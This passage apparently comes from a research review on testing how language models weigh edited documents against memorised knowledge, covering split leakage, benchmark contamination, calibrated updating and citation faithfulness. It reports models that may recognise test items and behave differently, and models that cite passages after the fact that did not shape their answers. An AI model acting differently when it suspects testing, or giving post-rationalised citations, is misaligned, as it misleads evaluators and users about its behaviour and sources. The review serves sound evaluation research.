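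The program adds to the risk by splitting the collection by item rather than by passage. The 49,094 items from one source come from at most 19,035 passages, so many test questions must concern a passage that also appears in the training set with a different edit. Xu and colleagues prevented this by keeping all the questions about a given paper on the same side of the split. Ju and colleagues left training and testing models to future work, so these faults are possible but have not been observed.

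A model can also exploit a pattern in a set of images. Every edited animal in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* has exactly one extra leg, so a model trained on those pictures could answer three for every bird and five for every four-legged mammal without counting. Adding ordinary animals and animals with one leg missing would make that rule fail.

Some evidence suggests that training carries over to new kinds of edit. In Xu and colleagues' study, standard distillation made the student model report less often that evidence was missing. Training on matched pairs reversed more than half of that decline, even though the pairs contained changed answers and no deletions. The student still handled missing evidence worse than it had before any distillation. Li and colleagues trained image models on questions about place and time, and the models also improved on questions about colour, but much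 less on counting.

A stricter test would withhold whole types of edit from training. For example, a researcher could train on changed names and numbers, then test on deletions and changed comparisons. If the model improved only on names and numbers, it probably learned just those edits.

Publishing a test can also weaken it, because later models may train on its answers. Augenstein notes that this has happened with many standard benchmarks, and that scores can drop sharply after small changes in wording. A conflict item is especially vulnerable because it works only if the model has not already learned the edited answer. If a model has memorised that the pig in a particular picture has five legs, answering "five" is no longer evidence that it counted them. Researchers can keep some items private or generate new edits for each test, which is easy when a program makes the edits.

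### Whether models recognise edited material

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test than when it looks like a real user's request. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the false values in their passages. In 25.7% of its records, the answer gave both the passage's value and the value the model had learned, and objected that the source seemed wrong. This happened in 0.9% of records for Llama-3.1-8B, once for Qwen2.5-7B, and never for the three smaller Qwen models.

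The researchers describe this as detecting the manipulation. The objections show that the model had learned the correct value and compared it with the passage. But the model would have the same reason to object to an honest mistake in a real document, so the objections don't show that it believed someone was testing it.

Answers that give the document's value but object to it affect the score whatever the model believed. Abbas and colleagues' first marking rule discarded any answer that contained both values. They later counted such answers as following the document if they reported its value. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the original value in 56 cases, followed the document without objecting in 224, and followed it with an objection in 140. The share of answers from memory is 20.0% if the answers with objections are left out (56 ÷ 280) and 13.3% if they are included (56 ÷ 420). Human labellers tended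 to disagree with the later rule, often judging that these answers came from memory. Reporting objections as a separate category avoids the dispute.

Careless editing makes an edit easier to recognize. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, and the rates they measured were about twice as high as after they corrected this. A title that contradicts its passage both reveals the edit and supports the original answer. People who read the items without seeing the automatic labels helped expose faults in the method. In one round, 15 of 18 disagreements had a single cause, which the researchers then fixed.

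The effect of suspicion on scores is harder to establish. In CounterCount, warning models that some pictures had been altered improved their accuracy only slightly, so suspicion alone probably wouldn't have changed those results much. With documents, a suspicious model might follow the text more closely because it expects a reading test, or reject the text because it expects to be tricked.

Researchers can look for signs that a model has recognised a test or noticed that a passage was altered. They can hide a few edited items among many ordinary ones, search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, and compare its responses to planted errors with its responses to genuine errors of similar size. They can also ask the model in a separate conversation whether each passage looks altered. If the score is much higher on the passages it identifies as altered, the score may not predict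 behaviour with ordinary documents. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### How far the answer should move

Most conflict items present one piece of decisive evidence and record whether the answer changed. Real evidence is often weaker, and a model should respond to weak evidence with a small change in confidence. Two models can score the same on decisive evidence even if one also reverses its answer after reading a vague forum remark.

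Hagström and colleagues' score records partial changes. The model judges whether a claim is true, false or undecidable, first without the evidence and then with it. For each of the three verdicts, they compute how much of the possible change took place:

Δ = (*P*_after − *P*_before) ÷ (1 − *P*_before) if the probability rose or stayed the same

Δ = (*P*_after − *P*_before) ÷ *P*_before if it fell

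The score is the average of Δ over the three verdicts, with the sign reversed for verdicts that the evidence should make less likely. It lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and a model's probability for "true" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while its probability for "false" rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and "undecidable" stays at 0.1. The three values after sign reversal are 0.67, 0.57 and 0, so the score is 0.41.

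Measuring how much a model's confidence changes doesn't show whether it changed by the right amount. A model that becomes completely certain gets the highest score, even if the evidence was a single unreliable report. Judging whether the change was proportionate requires evidence of known strength. Many tests don't state how reliable the source is, so there is no correct amount of change to compare the result with.

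A test could supply one by using several independent reports, each of which is right 80% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, every report that a claim is true multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. A model that starts by giving the claim a 10% chance should then respond as follows:

| Reports that the claim is true | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
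| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

A model that jumps to 99% after one report updates too much, and one that is still at 15% after three updates too little. An ordinary conflict test with three reports would catch the second model but give the first a perfect score. The prompt would have to state that the reports are independent, since a model could reasonably discount three websites that copied the same article.

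DRUID's labels could support a rougher test with natural evidence. They distinguish evidence that clearly supports or refutes a claim from several kinds of insufficient evidence that lean one way or the other. A model's confidence in a claim should, on average, increase as the labels go from refuting to supporting. For pictures, a researcher could change a banana from yellow to blue in small steps, or gradually uncover a dog's fifth leg, and compare the model's probabilities with the share of people who report the change at each step.

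### Citations added after the answer

Many systems cite passages behind their answers, but a cited passage may not have influenced the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement. A model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation would be correct but not faithful. The researchers call this *post-rationalisation*.

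To look for it, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They took short phrases from its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase. It did in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

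Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted phrase. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

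Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved 9–15% of the citations on three collections based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. The control showed that when the model had already cited a passage elsewhere in its answer, the result depends greatly on which citations are counted. The model cited 79–90% of these passages after planting, but by design it had cited all of them before. Counting only the citation attached to the planted statement gave 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the same statement, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

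A citation that moves does not reliably show where the answer came from, but it also does not show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the correct article and then chosen a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the words of the answer, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer.

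Abbas and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their edits show which answers came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers that repeated the original value carried a citation, compared with 93–98% of the answers that followed the edited passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost useless for telling whether a model used the passage or its memory.

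They also tried software that judges whether a passage supports a claim. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages, even when it examined only the cited passage. They say this is because a model answering from memory will choose a passage that agrees with it. That explanation applies to ordinary documents, where the passage agrees with the model's memory and even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong. It cannot explain this result, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage, including the 35 that were cited, so a simple search for the value would have caught all 35.

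Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods. The best one measures how much the passages change the probability of the disputed word. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. They consider the method too inaccurate to act on because it measures what the model had learned rather than what it used to answer.

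Training models to answer correctly does not seem to fix their citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one did so slightly more often on the web-based collection. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points. It also gave every model the same five passages, so it does not show how the agents cite when they run their own searches.

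A developer can test whether a citation is faithful by changing the decisive detail in the cited passage, and in any other passage that states it, then asking again. If the answer stays the same, the citation was misleading. If it changes, the passage can influence the answer, although the model may still have relied on memory when its memory and the passage agreed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish whether a citation is faithful, and uses activation patching to find the components that influence when a model cites a document.
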